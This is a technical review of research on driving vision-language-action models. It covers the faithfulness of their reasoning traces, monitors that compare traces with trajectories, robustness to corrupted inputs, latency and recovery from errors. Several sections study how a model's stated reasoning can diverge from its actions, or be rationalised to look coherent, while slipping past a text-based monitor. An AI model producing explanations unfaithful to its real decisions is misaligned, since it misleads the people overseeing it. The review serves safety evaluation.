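Foutter and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a model's stated reasoning to agree with its final action. They separate functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. In 200 scenes, they compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

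They therefore trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to check five links: from the scene to its description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the decision, and from both the justification and the decision to the trajectory. The training reward is

−(trajectory error) + sum of log *c*

where *c* is the critic's estimated probability that a link is consistent. If the critic is nearly certain that all five links hold, the sum is close to zero. A single link with a *c* of 0.1 costs 2.3 points. The table compares models trained from the same starting point on about 20,000 German scenes. A trace counts as consistent only if all five links hold.

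| Training reward | Trajectory error (m) | Consistent traces (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting point) | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Trajectory error only | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Trajectory error, plus a test with swapped traces | 4.20 | 43.9 |
| Similarity to an expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Trajectory error, plus Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 |

Pinocchio made the traces much more consistent, with a small loss in accuracy. But Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and graded the results, so part of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

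Consistency between a model's trace and its actions also doesn't prove that the trace caused the actions. Foutter and colleagues show mathematically that if a model's actions come from its trace, the two must be consistent, but the converse doesn't hold. A model can learn to write a coherent explanation for a decision it made some other way, and rewarding coherent explanations may teach it to do so. The team did not replace the trained model's traces to check whether they caused its actions.

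Another test used 66 scenes with hazards such as fires and oncoming cars edited in. The Pinocchio-trained model responded correctly in both text and trajectory in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too small a difference to show that one model is better. But every model failed to get both right in more than 90% of the scenes.

### Checking the text against the trajectory

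A separate program can compare each trace with its trajectory while the car drives and raise an alarm when they differ. This check works even if the trace has no effect on the trajectory. The comparison is difficult because the trace describes lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of positions.

In one case from *Drive the Thoughts*, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move slightly left to avoid a bin, and its planned path matched. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left. The path looks like a contradiction when measured from the direction the car was pointing, because the road curved right and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right.

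The researchers gave language models this lane information and asked them to judge the 100 reliable traces, 26 of which did not match their trajectories. The table includes Jev 1.14, a model that picks from fixed answers without writing text.

| Method | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase dictionary | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, positions only | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
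| Claude Opus 5.5, with lanes | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lanes | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with lanes | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14, with lanes | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Lane information helped every judge. Only the dictionary and Jev were fast enough to roughly keep up with a model that replans ten times a second, but Jev raised more than five times as many false alarms as Opus 5.5.

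Annotators judged mismatched trajectories unsafe more often than matched ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). With Opus 5.5 and lane information, the check flagged all seven unsafe mismatched trajectories, along with 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. The check can't catch a false trace if the car follows it. A car that stops for an imaginary speed bump passes, and so does one that accelerates because its trace wrongly describes the road as clear. People had already removed unreliable traces from this test, so a car on the road would need another way to filter them out.

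*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) proposes a different alarm, which checks whether the trace changes when noise, fog or bad light is added to the images. In 1,996 scenes, Alpamayo R1's trajectories moved 5.3 times as much when the trace changed as when it stayed the same. The damaged images may have changed both, so this isn't evidence that the trace affects the trajectory. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between changes in reasoning and in trajectory under corrupted inputs, and Mayumu and colleagues found cases in which blur changed the trajectory but not the trace. The alarm also needs an undamaged image for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have.

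Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that Alpamayo R1's average planning error was 11.8% lower when it wrote its full reasoning trace than when they cut the text off after one token. This suggests the text is useful, but cutting it off also puts the model in a state that was rare in training, which could itself increase the error. They acknowledge that dummy text of the same length would be a better control.

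Cercola and colleagues tested the trace as a hazard alarm. A simple detector using the model's visual features caught 71% of the situations that called for braking. Adding the trace raised this to 87%, but it also raised false alarms from 11% to 18%. With a better visual detector, adding the trace increased detection by only 0.9 percentage points but false alarms by 16.7.

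## Decisions that change from moment to moment or come too late

A model's reasoning trace can match its trajectory at every replanning step and the car can still drive badly, because the decisions are inconsistent from one step to the next. A decision is unstable if it changes when nothing relevant in the scene has changed, for example if the model plans to pass a parked van on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. Braking because a child has run into the road isn't unstable, since the scene warrants the change. A decision is late if it was right for the scene the cameras recorded but the scene has since changed, as when a car pulls out into a gap that has already closed.

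Tests that score one frame at a time miss both problems. If passing the van on either side is safe, each plan gets full marks. But the car follows only the beginning of each plan before the next one replaces it, so it would steer left and right in turn and head roughly straight for the van. These tests also miss lateness, because a recorded frame stays the same however long the model takes. Closed-loop tests can miss it too. CARLA benchmarks usually stop the simulated clock while the model computes, so even a three-second delay doesn't affect the driving.

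### Answers that depend on the order of the options

In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs multiple-choice questions about driving images, then repeated each question with its four options in a different order. In the strict version, a model had to answer correctly every time.

Part of the resulting drop is easy to predict. Suppose a model always answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and picks at random among the four options on the rest. It is right on a single try with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and right four times in a row with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)/4⁴. The last column of the table gives the four-in-a-row score this predicts from each model's single-try score. All figures are percentages.

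| Model | Right on one try | Right in every order | Predicted from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1 | 69.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4 | 58.1 | 54.0 |
| CogVLM | 53.1 | 29.3 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 41.8 | 18.7 | 22.7 |

Guessing accounts for most of the drop. Chang and colleagues blame guessing in one place and sensitivity to the order of the options in another. The drop alone can't distinguish the two, because once the options are shuffled, a model that always picks the first option when unsure is right a quarter of the time on those questions, the same as if it guessed at random.

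The team also tested whether models can predict how a scene will develop, which a planner must do for its decisions to suit the scene the car will meet. The models watched five seconds of video and answered questions about a moment up to 12 seconds later. GPT-4o's strict score was 66.1% when it could see the frame in question, 59.1% when predicting one second ahead and 31.6% when predicting 12 seconds ahead.

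Some of that decline is unavoidable, because five seconds of video can't show whether a light will have changed 12 seconds later. But LLaVA-Video scored 43.4% at 12 seconds, despite doing worse than GPT-4o when the models could see the frame, so GPT-4o must have missed some things that were predictable. These are general models, several of them old, answering questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a driving VLA changes its plan.

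To address this, the team trained a VLM to describe future frames from past ones, using its own descriptions of the real future frames as the target. Its score at 12 seconds rose from 38.1% to 43.6%. Nearly half of the gain came from having the model describe each intermediate second before answering, which slows the model down.

### Explanations that change by chance

Alpamayo picks each word of its reasoning trace at random from the likely candidates, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. When Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo R1 on each of 100 clips with three different seeds, the traces differed in 88 of the clips.

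Some of these differences may be harmless. "Slow down for the lead vehicle" and "decelerate because the car ahead is close" describe the same decision. The 300 traces contained only 158 distinct sentences, so the model often reuses stock phrases. A changed trace matters if it gives a different speed or steering decision, or a different cause. The cause matters because a car slowing for a pedestrian and a car slowing for a bend may act the same now but should act differently two seconds later. The count of 88 includes paraphrases as well as real changes, so it is an upper limit on how often the decision changed.

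The team then blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of their area. Of 265 usable outputs, both the trace and the trajectory changed in 221, only the trajectory in 38, only the trace in 5, and neither in 1. Mayumu and colleagues call the 38 cases "silent failures" because someone monitoring the trace would not notice that the trajectory had changed.

Chance could explain many of the changes in the text. If three traces for a clip aren't all the same, at least two of the three pairs differ, so two runs on the same undamaged clip disagreed between 59% and 88% of the time. With blur, the text changed 85% of the time. Unless the blurred run used the same seed as the clean one, the blur may have caused few additional changes.

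### A changed explanation as a warning

Priyadershi and Frtunikj kept the seed fixed when they tested Alpamayo R1 in *Lost in Fog*. They applied eight disturbances to 1,996 scenes: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, darkness, and excessive brightness. The model's reasoning trace changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. The trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average when the trace changed and by 4.1 metres when it did not.

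These figures are much larger than the shift at a typical point because each combines the shifts of all 64 points in the trajectory, taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If every point moves by *d*, the figure is √64 × *d*, or 8*d*. A figure of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. A shift of 2.7 metres can still put a car in the wrong lane. But the average error compared with the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres under the strongest noise, so many of the shifted trajectories were about as close to that path as before.

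The researchers counted a trace as changed if a single word differed. They considered measuring similarity in meaning instead, but that measure gave "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" a score above 0.85, where 1 is identical. They report that 98.9% of the changed traces had a different action word or reference to an object, and conclude that paraphrases are rare. That conclusion may be too strong, since replacing "lead vehicle" with "car ahead" could also count as a different reference.

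The table shows how well a changed trace would work as an alarm for a large shift in the trajectory. All figures are percentages.

| Disturbance | Traces changed | Large shifts caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light fog | 16.9 | 76.5 | 3.7 |
| Heavy fog | 33.8 | 60.0 | 10.2 |
| Darkness | 39.0 | 63.5 | 12.8 |
| Weakest noise | 18.1 | 78.7 | 4.1 |
| Strongest noise | 52.7 | 63.3 | 27.1 |

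The alarm works less well as image damage increases. A "large" shift is one above 5 metres on the combined measure, or about 0.6 metres per point, so detecting one does not necessarily prevent a crash. The model's text can't serve as a warning either, because its statements that the lane is clear are worded just as confidently with damaged images as with good ones.

The correlation supports using a changed trace as a sign that the model's interpretation of the scene has shifted, but it does not prove that the trace changed the trajectory. The fixed seed may also have inflated the correlation. If the program draws the words and the trajectory's starting noise from the same stream of random numbers, changing the trace's length also changes that noise. The trajectory would then move for reasons unrelated to the images or the meaning of the text. Rerunning the clean images with a new seed would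 show how large this effect is.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the traces from consecutive frames when a car is on the road and has no clean image to compare with. Mayumu and colleagues' result is a problem for this idea, because the trace may keep changing even in perfect weather if the model samples its words at random at each step. Always choosing the most likely word would remove that source of false alarms, but the alarm would still have to ignore changes in the trace that reflect real changes in the scene.

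Cleaning up the images didn't help much. None of the six standard image filters that the researchers tried made a statistically significant difference.

### Corrupted sensors and prompts

A driving model's text input can also go wrong. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboDriveBench, a benchmark built from 5,689 nuScenes frames, with six kinds of sensor damage and five kinds of prompt corruption. The table gives the average trajectory error in metres. The sensor column shows the range across darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur.

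| Model | Clean | Damaged sensors | Wrong characters in the prompt | Missing words | Passengers' conversation added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.77–0.86 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.08–1.10 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.49–0.65 | 0.44 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 | 0.40–0.57 | 0.42 | 1.35 | 0.44 |

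In the last three columns the road is the same as in the clean test, so nothing in the scene justifies a different plan. The largest errors in the table come from bad text, not bad images. Liao and colleagues suggest that DriveVLM is sensitive to wrong characters because it answers a chain of questions and carries its mistakes forward. RoboDriveVLM, they suggest, has one short prompt, so each lost word matters more. They didn't test these explanations separately. They also rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on a common base model, so the original systems may behave differently.

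The average error in the last column leaves out frames for which the model produced no valid trajectory. With passengers' conversation in its prompt, OpenEMMA failed in this way on 2,919 frames, just over half. The team's corrected score multiplies the error by one plus the share of invalid outputs, so a model that failed on every second frame would have its error multiplied by only 1.5. When a trajectory is missing, a moving car has to keep following an old one, so its next decision comes late.

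Liao and colleagues' remedy briefly retrains the model on 32 test samples, using the answer from whichever set of sensors gives the most confident output. It cut the error when words were missing from 1.35 to 0.67 metres, still well above the error with clean inputs. People can also deliberately corrupt a model's inputs to change its actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) survey such attacks in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*.

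### How far the car travels before the plan arrives

Alpamayo processes its camera images together but writes its reasoning trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the hardware has to run the whole language backbone, whose weights take up about 15 gigabytes according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

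Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, timed each stage of Alpamayo 1.5 on an RTX PRO 6000, a powerful workstation graphics card. Encoding the images took 87 milliseconds, reading them into the language model with the rest of the input took 165, writing the reasoning trace took 272 and generating the trajectory took 193, for a total of 717 milliseconds. Writing the trace was the slowest stage, even though a typical trace has only about 16 tokens.

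Cercola and colleagues' research set-up was slower. They report 2.30 seconds per replan, as a baseline for showing that their stopping constraint adds only 3.8 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car travels

13.9 × 2.30 ≈ 32 metres

before such a plan is ready. Braking at 3 m/s² then takes another 32 metres, so the delay doubles the stopping distance. It can be worse still if a pedestrian steps out just after the model has received its frames. If the model finishes one plan before it starts the next, the pedestrian first influences the driving almost 4.6 seconds later, after 64 metres.

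While the car waits for a new plan, it can follow the previous one, which covers 6.4 seconds. If that plan already included braking, a late replacement does little harm. The delay is dangerous when a hazard appears after the model made the previous plan.

The 2.30 seconds also includes sampling six trajectories, which a research test may need but a car may not. The table shows how much the time depends on the set-up. Jetson Thor is a compact computer for machines such as robots.

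| Model and hardware | Trajectories | Time per plan (s) | Distance at 50 km/h (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Cercola and colleagues' set-up | 6 | 2.30 | 32 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, workstation card | 1 | 0.72 | 10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Jetson Thor | 1 | 3.77 | 52 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's own figure | Not stated | 0.099 | 1.4 |

NVIDIA says in *Alpamayo-R1* that the model is fast enough for a car because it runs in 99 milliseconds and cars typically require a response within 100. It measured this on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, which is also a workstation card, not a chip made for cars. Li and colleagues measured 704 milliseconds for the released version of the model on the same class of card.

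NVIDIA doesn't state the size of the model it timed. That model wrote 40 tokens in 70 milliseconds, or 1.75 milliseconds per token. Reading 15 gigabytes of weights in 1.75 milliseconds would require a memory speed of almost 9 terabytes per second, and the card's is about 1.8. The timed model is therefore probably smaller or more compressed, or produces several tokens at once. The timing shows that a fast version is possible, but the failures researchers have found in the released model, and that model's abilities, may not carry over to the fast version.

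### Shortening the delay

When Alpamayo samples several trajectories, it writes a separate reasoning trace for each. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) had all the trajectories share one trace and removed wasted memory operations. Together, these changes cut the delay by up to 69%. The trajectories remained about as varied as before, which suggests that differences between the traces contributed little to the variety. The method saves less time when the car needs only one trajectory.

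FlashDrive speeds up every stage. Three of the four frames from each camera were already in the previous input, so it reuses their stored results and processes only the newest frame. It also skips some steps of trajectory generation and stores the backbone's weights at lower precision. These changes reduced the time per plan on the workstation card from 717 to 151 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres. On Jetson Thor, the time fell from 3.77 to 0.94 seconds, in which the car still travels 13 metres.

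The effect on accuracy is mixed. The error of the best of six trajectories rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres, while the error of a single trajectory fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres. Reusing old frames had made the trajectories worse until Li and colleagues retrained the action expert to handle them. In 100 AlpaSim scenes, the share of runs that left the road fell from 41% to 32%, but the share that drove in the wrong lane rose from 45% to 51%. The collision rate fell from 19% to 15%, though a difference of four collisions in 100 scenes could easily be due to chance.

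FlashDrive also made consecutive plans more consistent, lowering a plan-deviation score from 0.24 to 0.16. The reused frames may be part of the reason, since they carry the same stored information from one plan to the next. A low score isn't always good, because a model that ignored every new hazard would also have very consistent plans.

FlashDrive writes the trace faster by having a small draft model propose several tokens at once, which the full model checks in a single pass. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (Dinh, Khan and Salim, 2026) adapts this method with a draft model that relies mainly on the car's recent motion. In routine scenes, that is often enough to predict a phrase about keeping the lane. When something unexpected appears, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the full model rejects the draft and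 supplies its own token based on the images.

This makes the reasoning step about four times as fast. If the full model always chooses its most likely token, the explanation is the same as the one it would have written alone. But each rejected draft takes time, so the gain is probably smallest in surprising scenes, where a quick decision matters most.

A more drastic option is to write text only when the scene requires it. In NVIDIA's breakdown, a version of its model without reasoning takes 29 milliseconds instead of 99, and *Alpamayo-R1* lists reasoning on demand as future work. The gate that Ling and colleagues added to SimLingo already does this in CARLA. Leaving out the text may make driving worse in difficult scenes. In 75 demanding AlpaSim scenes, NVIDIA's model left the road in 11% of runs with reasoning, compared with 17% for a version trained without it. A gate must also detect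 a surprising scene before the model has reasoned about it. If it fails to, the car gets a quick plan that doesn't account for the surprise.

Faster planning also makes instability easier to fix. A car can ignore momentary changes in its plans by switching to a new decision only after three plans in a row agree on it. At 717 milliseconds per plan, the switch takes 2.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 30 metres. At 151 milliseconds, it takes less than half a second and the car travels about 6 metres. Even 6 metres may be too far when a child runs into the road, so such a system would need to allow emergency braking without waiting for three plans to agree.

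## Small errors that grow, and failure to recover

A late or unstable decision leaves the car slightly off the position, heading or speed a good driver would have had. The next decision often corrects this. But a model that learned by copying good drivers has seen few such corrections, so it is more likely to make a second mistake in this unusual situation. That mistake can take the car further off, a problem researchers call compounding error.

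In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at junctions in AlpaSim with a driving model called garage. When they gave the model camera views from the human driver's recorded positions, its plan left a 1-metre corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames. When the model drove itself and planned from wherever it ended up, the figure was 12%.

### How fast errors can add up

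In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad compounding error can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the argument for a drive of *T* decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let *ε* be the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations the expert gets into. The expected total cost then satisfies

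*J*(model) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*

The number of decisions enters twice because a longer drive has more chances for a first mistake and more time for things to go wrong afterwards.

The other bound applies to a model that has learned what to do in situations it gets into itself. Here *ε* is the error rate in those situations, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

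*J*(model) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uTε*

This grows in proportion to *T* only if *u* stays small on longer drives, which requires that the expert can return to normal driving within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

Take 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, and an error rate of 0.001. The bounds on the extra cost are

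plain imitation: 100² × 0.001 = 10

corrected in its own situations: *u* × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1*u*

If a mistake never adds more than 5 to the cost, the second bound is 0.5. With 200 decisions, the first bound rises to 40 and the second only to 1.

Both figures are worst-case bounds, so actual errors may be fewer. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the first bound with a model that is completely lost after its first error. In the example, such a model has a 9.5% chance of making an error during the 100 decisions. If it does, it is lost for about half of the drive on average, so the expected number of wrong decisions per drive is 4.9, about half the bound. A model that corrects some of its errors does better. The comparison also makes the second bound look better than it should, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve in the odd situations a model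 gets itself into than in the ones an expert chooses.

Ross and colleagues reach the second bound with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model first learns from the expert's drives. It then drives by itself while the expert labels each situation with the right action. The researchers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the model and repeat. After enough rounds, at least one of the models meets the second bound to within a constant. Here *ε* is the lowest error rate that any single model of the same type could achieve on all the situations collected, so the method helps little if the model is too simple to learn the corrections.

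### Where driving models correct themselves

Driving models correct many small errors. The *LaWanle* benchmark has 269 turns from AlpaSim and two similar simulators, Odyssey and HUGSIM. In HUGSIM, the models drove each turn from eight slightly different starts, some with the car pointing 3 degrees off or going 1 m/s too fast or too slow. Those heading and speed errors had disappeared by the time the car was 10 metres from the junction.

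Inside the junction, small errors were much more dangerous. The *LaWanle* team selected turns that three models normally completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance. When the rotation was in the direction each model was more sensitive to, the models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs.

The team also tried the reverse. They took 71 turns that models had failed and rotated each plan just enough to cancel the car's heading error. The typical rotation was less than 2 degrees, but with it the models completed 36 of the turns. When the plans were rotated by the same amount in a random direction, the models completed three. About half of the failed turns therefore needed only a small correction.

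Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA, two driving VLAs that were not among the three models in the 4-degree test, also had trouble with turns. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 66% of turns in AlpaSim, 42% in HUGSIM and 28% in Odyssey, while AutoVLA completed 19%, 42% and 13%. But in NAVSIM, which always starts from or near a position the human driver reached, AutoVLA was one of four models whose plans passed a stricter check on 86% to 95% of turns.

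After one failed turn, the car can also miss the rest of its route. In Odyssey, the six released models each failed to reach between 16% and 40% of the turns, mostly because they had already left the route at an earlier junction.

### Four ways to fail at recovery

Once an error has put the car in a bad position, recovery can fail in different ways:

- The model doesn't register the error and carries on as if the car were where it should be.
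- It registers that something is wrong but repeats the action that has just failed.
- It tries a new action but still misreads the scene in the same way.
- It stops safely and never gets going again.

A model that doesn't detect its error needs better monitoring, while one that keeps repeating an action needs a record of what it has tried. Neither fix helps if the model has misinterpreted the scene, because it will base each new action on that mistake. Any of these problems can make the car stop permanently, as can excessive caution when the model has interpreted the scene correctly. Collision counts don't capture this failure, but a stopped car can block a junction, and robotaxis have become stuck on real streets.

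Repeating a failed action can be reasonable if something relevant has changed since the first attempt. In one Fail2Drive run, a vehicle blocked the lane, and the car tried to pass it on the right and failed. The car then reversed to make room, tried the same manoeuvre again and completed the route.

### An early lane change

SteerVLA, the two-part model from Gao and colleagues, has a high driving score of 90.7 on Bench2Drive, but the team describes cases where it changed lanes too early or too aggressively. This left the car in an unexpected position relative to the surrounding traffic, and the model then failed to recover safely.

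The SteerVLA team attributes this failure to training data that consists mostly of expert driving, with too few examples of bad positions and how to get out of them. This explanation fits the theory well, but the team didn't test it or report how often the failure happened. SteerVLA also has only a front camera, which the team blames for other failures involving vehicles approaching from the side or behind. After an early lane change, the most dangerous car may be outside the camera's view, so more recovery examples might not be enough.

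SteerVLA and SimLingo both scored 100 on five routes where the car loses grip and has to regain control. Loss of grip is a standard CARLA situation, so the training data probably includes examples of how to handle it. SteerVLA can evidently recover from some disturbances, and it may struggle only in positions that the expert never got into.

### Checking each plan and searching for a way out

*AUTOAGENTO* presents a system, AutoAgent0, that leaves the driving model as it is and supervises it on the road. It works in three steps.

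A separate detector with its own camera, lidar and radar lists the objects around the car, so it may still find a pedestrian that the driving model misses.

A rule-based verifier then scores each trajectory the driving model proposes:

score = *C* × *A* × *P* × (5*S* + 5*G* + 2*L*)/12

*C* is zero if the trajectory leads to a collision within a set time, *A* is zero if it ends off the road, and *P* is zero if it comes too close to hitting a pedestrian. *S* is 1 if the car keeps enough time before any possible collision, *G* measures progress from 0 to 1, and *L* is 1 if the trajectory ends near the middle of a lane. The verifier rejects any trajectory that scores below 0.43. A trajectory that scores zero on two of the three terms in the brackets gets at most 5/12, or 0.42, so it is rejected. One that makes no progress but is otherwise perfect gets 7/12, or 0.58, so the car is allowed to wait.

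If the verifier rejects every proposal, a VLM looks at the front camera's images and picks a recovery manoeuvre from a list of 15, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing in the next lane. A program tries different distances and speeds for the manoeuvre, and the verifier checks each version. If none passes, the VLM is given the reasons and chooses again. After three unsuccessful choices, the car brakes.

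The table shows success rates on Fail2Drive, in percent, for three driving models without and with AutoAgent0. Claude Opus 5 chose the manoeuvres.

| Driving model | Standard routes | Changed routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 36.3 → 69.0 | 27.6 → 69.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0 → 85.7 | 52.7 → 81.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 → 95.3 | 75.0 → 85.3 |

Weaker driving models gained more from AutoAgent0. Part of the gain for UniAD and SparseDriveV2 must come from better sensors, because both normally use only cameras. BridgeDrive had less room to improve, and its supervisor was also less independent because it uses a detector adapted from BridgeDrive's own. None of the three is a driving VLA, so the results don't show how much AutoAgent0 would help SimLingo or Alpamayo.

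### Collisions that become permanent stops

Adding the parts of AutoAgent0 to SparseDriveV2 one at a time shows what each contributes. The figures are averages over standard and changed routes.

| System | Success rate (%) | Collisions per route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4 | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0 | 0.095 |
| With improved object detection as well | 74.0 | 0.050 |
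| With the recovery search as well | 83.4 | 0.145 |

The verifier alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the success rate fell, because a car that only brakes will often not finish its route. In a separate test on 160 routes, six other supervisors using the same detector also all lowered SparseDriveV2's success rate, from 63.8% to between 46.3% and 61.3%.

The recovery search got many of the stopped cars moving again but nearly tripled the collisions, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, which is still about a third of the original rate. Even with the search, some cars that AutoAgent0 kept from colliding stayed stopped until the test ended. This happened most on routes with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, where often none of the 15 manoeuvres fitted the available space.

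A stricter verifier makes the trade-off worse. On 34 routes, the usual threshold of 0.43 led to two collisions and two timeouts, while a threshold of 0.84 led to no collisions but 12 timeouts. Smaller differences in this test may be due to chance, since a threshold of 0.45, almost the same as 0.43, led to five collisions.

### New manoeuvres, same misreading

The choice of manoeuvre matters as much as having a list to choose from. When AutoAgent0 picked manoeuvres at random, its success rate was 73.0%, slightly worse than just braking. Letting the VLM choose up to three times, without feedback on earlier rejections, gave 77.3%. Adding the reason its previous choice had failed raised the rate to 83.4%, so avoiding repeated mistakes accounts for much of the benefit.

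Feedback doesn't help much if the VLM misunderstands the scene. In one run with a vehicle blocking the way, Qwen3.5-9B chose to creep forward, then swerve left, then creep forward again. Throughout, it misread how the blocking vehicle was moving, which side was free and where the road was, so counting its different manoeuvres would give the false impression that it was adapting. The car collided and then ran out of time after completing 72.9% of the route.

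Opus 5 completed the same route by reversing and trying again. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the other vehicle's motion at first, but it braked and waited long enough to recognize that the vehicle wasn't moving, then passed on the right. Waiting was a good choice under uncertainty because the model could still correct its mistake, whereas creeping towards the vehicle used up the space needed for another attempt.

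This is one route, and the three VLMs' results were closer on average. AutoAgent0 succeeded on 80.5% of routes with Qwen and 83.4% with either Opus or Astra. It had 0.210 collisions per route with Qwen, 0.145 with Opus and 0.125 with Astra.

### Four seconds to choose

All these results come from a simulator that paused while the VLM chose a manoeuvre. In a separate timing test, a typical choice took 4.4 seconds with Astra, 4.7 with Opus and 8.9 with Qwen. At 50 km/h, a car travels 65 metres in 4.7 seconds.

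The delay matters less if the car has already stopped. A real car could brake as soon as the verifier rejects its plans, then run the VLM while stationary. The verifier needs only about 0.08 seconds to check a set of trajectories, although the detector adds about 0.3 seconds whenever it runs. But *AUTOAGENTO* didn't test braking first, and stopping would be dangerous in some places, such as in front of a fast car on a crossing road.

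### Correcting a failed trajectory

Training can instead make the driving model itself less likely to fail. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts with trajectories that its model got wrong and looks for the smallest change that would make each one safe.

Suppose a model plans to pass a parked van but would scrape its mirror, while the human driver in the recording waited behind the van. Training on the human's path would teach the model to wait, although passing with a little more room would have been fine. RefineDrive instead searches a collection of human trajectories, starting with those whose motion most resembles the failed plan. A simulator checks each candidate in the current scene, and the search stops at the first one that avoids a collision, stays on the road and keeps a sufficient time margin. The model then learns to describe the failure and give the correction.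 On the road, it plans directly, without a failed plan to correct.

After this training, the model goes through reinforcement learning. The reward gives safe trajectories 2 to 2.75 points and unsafe ones at most 1, so extra progress can never make up for a collision.

The table shows NAVSIM scores out of 100.

| Corrections used in training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
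| None | 87.7 | 91.2 |
| The human driver's path | 88.2 | 91.6 |
| The smallest safe correction | 88.6 | 91.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. The model with the smallest corrections ends up only 0.1 points ahead of the one with the human path, but it avoids collisions better (98.7 compared with 98.1) and makes less progress (87.2 compared with 89.0).

Sun and colleagues tested RefineDrive only on NAVSIM, which is not a closed-loop test. A more basic limitation is that each correction starts from the recorded position, before anything has gone wrong, so the model learns to avoid a first mistake, which lowers *ε*, but not how to recover from one. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It pairs dangerous trajectories with safer alternatives from the same starting point, which improved the model's NAVSIM score by 1.3% to 89.1.

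### Training on the model's own failures

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show how misleading an open-loop result can be. They reconstructed street scenes from nuScenes and inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. After each round of training, they tested the model and generated more examples of the situations in which it still failed. A rule-based driver supplied the correct behaviour.

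Five rounds of training raised the share of AutoVLA's plans that were collision-free in open-loop tests from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when the trained model drove in closed loop, it hit the pedestrian about twice as often as before. Two further rounds of training, this time closed-loop, reversed that increase. The table shows the percentages of pedestrian collisions and safe passages, in that order, for closed-loop driving in 163 scenes.

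| Model | Original | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 35.6 / 59.5 | 74.9 / 22.7 | 12.3 / 78.5 |
| ReCogDrive | 43.6 / 15.3 | 9.8 / 42.9 | 4.9 / 85.9 |

ReCogDrive improved at both stages, so open-loop training doesn't always make driving worse. It just can't be trusted without a closed-loop test.

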